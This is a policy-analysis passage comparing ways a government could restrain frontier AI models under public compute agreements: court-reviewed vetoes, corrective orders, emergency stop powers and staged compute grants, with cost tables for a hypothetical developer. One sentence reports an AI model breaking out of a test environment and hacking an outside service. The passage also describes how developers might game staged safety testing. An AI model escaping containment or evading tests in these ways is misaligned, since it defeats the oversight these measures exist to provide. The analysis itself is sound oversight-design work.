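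The earlier figures allow a rough comparison of this design with the other two. The 100 companies, the tests and the costs are the same: $0.5 million per day of delay, $2 million for disclosure and $200 million for a stop order. Developers again heed half the flags voluntarily. Suppose the government goes to court over every flag they ignore, and each case takes 120 days. Suppose also that it wins two-thirds of its cases against dangerous models and a third of those against safe ones, though these rates are invented.

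| With a 30-day window | Information-only testing | Government must win in court | Binding veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 2 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Safe models stopped | 4.75 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Expected cost to each company | $17 million | $25 million | $44 million |
| Decision on the $30 million offer | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

On these numbers, the court design gets about two-thirds of the veto's extra safety, and companies would still sign. But companies in risky fields, whose models the tests flag 24 per cent of the time, would expect to lose about $33.5 million, so they would refuse. A 20-day window would cut their expected loss to $28.5 million and they would accept, but the government would have even less time to prepare its case.

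### Orders to fix a specific problem

A corrective order requires the developer to make specific changes. Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act would let officials issue such orders, according to her 19 November announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. She promised the full text later. In a compute agreement, the institute could issue the order, and Larkfield might have 20 days to make the fix and pass a new test. Larkfield could appeal to the panel.

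The July version already had some of this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an emergency order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Commerce Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order.

Another July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists measures milder than a shutdown, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving users to an earlier version. An order based on this list could require Larkfield to block questions about toxins but allow it to sell the rest of the product.

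Corrective orders address the objection that a veto blocks a whole model because of one flaw. In the example of 100 companies, a 20-day fix costs $10 million, while a stop order costs $200 million. If every flag led to such a fix, the expected cost of the orders per company would fall from $27 million to $1.35 million.

But officials would need to know which fix works, which takes more expertise than refusing permission. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill uses a single line of its definitions to create the official who would write most of its rules. The November update would add an Office of AI Security, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

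They would also need to know when a fix is good enough. The July text defines acceptable protection as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This test is close to the earlier formula for when to hold a model and is just as hard to apply.

Some problems have no fix. If Larkfield wants to publish the weights, for example, the only useful order may be one that forbids it. In such cases a corrective order has the same effect as a veto, so it should have the same safeguards.

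### A stop power for emergencies

A government could also let most models through but keep the power to stop the worst cases. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes a "residual emergency authority" for imminent threats that existing safety standards don't cover, subject to prompt court review. The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined on 19 November, would allow officials to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", in Jacobs's words. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text when they announced it (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

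The July FRONTIER Act has a more detailed version for "imminent catastrophic risk". The Commerce Secretary decides whether to issue an order, which lasts 45 days if provisional and 90 if final. The developer can get a fast hearing and then go to federal court. The Secretary has to justify the order at the hearing and needs a new finding to renew it. These rules address the objection that a stop order may stay in place because nobody in government wants the responsibility of lifting it. But the two orders together could last 135 days, which might be long enough to bankrupt a start-up.

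The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers in-house use and further development as well as release, so it reaches models that a condition tied to release would miss. The power applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 70 times what Larkfield could do with a million GPU hours. It would also be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so if a federal compute programme paid for a model that large, it might be unable to use a veto in its own agreement against the dangers that most justify one.

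The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An official could argue that any model that poses such a risk poses it now. Larkfield would answer that Congress wouldn't have added "imminent" unless it excluded some of these risks.

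Larkfield might also point out that people can get the same help with the toxin from another company's model. The bill is unclear about this defence. The bill covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", which helps Larkfield, but its separate exception for public information applies only to information available from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June, so a compute agreement should settle whether this defence counts.

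Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a "covered incident", and ignoring the order could cost up to $20 million a day. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the model would stay off while the Secretary reconsidered. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Anthropic waited 18 days in June for the government to lift its order, so a guaranteed answer within a week would be an improvement, although it would come from the official who gave the order.

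The act would not help a safety institute that finds a danger before release. A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so the toxin finding could never trigger an order. The bill may not even cover the kind of event that preceded it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced it days after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could say this happened during structured testing, but the government could reply that the test ended when the model left its controlled environment.

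Public compute recipients would be exempt in any case. The bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and to systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million to rent. At $2 per GPU hour, $100 million would rent 50 million hours, which is 50 times Sovereign AI's largest allocation. Academic and non-commercial projects are exempt whatever their size.

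An emergency power spares most developers the burden of a veto but leaves officials to decide under pressure what counts as an emergency. *Bureau of AI* objects that neither "serious and immediate danger" nor the "emergency" in California's November proposal for a shutdown power is a measurement. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, complains that officials would see a lot under the July FRONTIER Act but could "still only act on large events". Three of the Act's four kinds of reportable safety incident can occur without any harm.

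The hardest question for a compute agreement is whether a model can be an immediate danger before anyone outside the company has it. If the weights are published and the authority must wait until someone starts making the toxin, its order will come too late. The agreement could treat a serious finding as an immediate danger if Larkfield plans to publish the weights within 30 days. If Larkfield plans to offer the model as a service, the agreement could have the authority wait for signs of misuse.

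### Compute in stages

Staged compute lets the state stop a dangerous project before the model is finished. Suppose Larkfield receives its million GPU hours in three stages on 500 chips. At each checkpoint, the compute programme decides within a time limit whether to release the next stage, based on the institute's results. If the programme withholds it, Larkfield can appeal to the panel.

| Stage | GPU hours | Value at £2 an hour | Training time |
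|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | £200,000 | 8 days |
| 2 | 300,000 | £600,000 | 25 days |
| 3 | 600,000 | £1.2 million | 50 days |

After stage 1, Larkfield pauses and the institute spends 10 days testing a copy of the half-trained model. The institute finds nothing, so the programme releases the next 300,000 hours. After stage 2, the testers find that the model has begun to help with the toxin. The programme withholds stage 3 until Larkfield removes the relevant papers from its remaining training data and shows that this is enough. Larkfield then trains the model for another 50 days and submits the finished version.

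If Larkfield can't fix the problem, it loses about seven weeks, including the pauses, but not a finished product. The programme has spent £800,000 instead of £2 million, so stopping should be easier. The programme also doesn't need an injunction, because it only has to keep the next chips switched off. Staging therefore answers the objection that a veto comes after everyone has invested too much to accept it.

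The two pauses add 20 days to the run. Larkfield could keep training while the institute tested an earlier copy, but it would then use up to 120,000 GPU hours, worth £240,000, during each 10-day test on a model that might fail. Either way, the institute has three sets of tests to run instead of one, and a queue at any checkpoint would delay everything after it.

Larkfield could also take the stage 2 copy elsewhere and finish it on rented chips for £1.2 million. To prevent this, the programme would have to keep the copy on the public cluster, or the agreement would have to forbid further training elsewhere without the programme's consent. Larkfield might also save its biology papers for stage 3 so that the earlier copies look harmless. The programme should see the order of the training data before it approves the plan.

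The main weakness is that an early checkpoint may lack abilities that the finished model has. By the time the institute can test the finished model, the programme has no compute left to withhold. It could keep back 100,000 hours until after the final test, but they would be worth only £200,000, and a company expecting to earn £50 million from the model would give them up. The agreement would therefore still need another condition for the finished model, such as the waiting period. Tests on earlier checkpoints could help the programme prepare for that stage. If the testers had found signs of the toxin problem after stage 2, the government's lawyers could start gathering expert evidence 50 days before the final 30-day period began.
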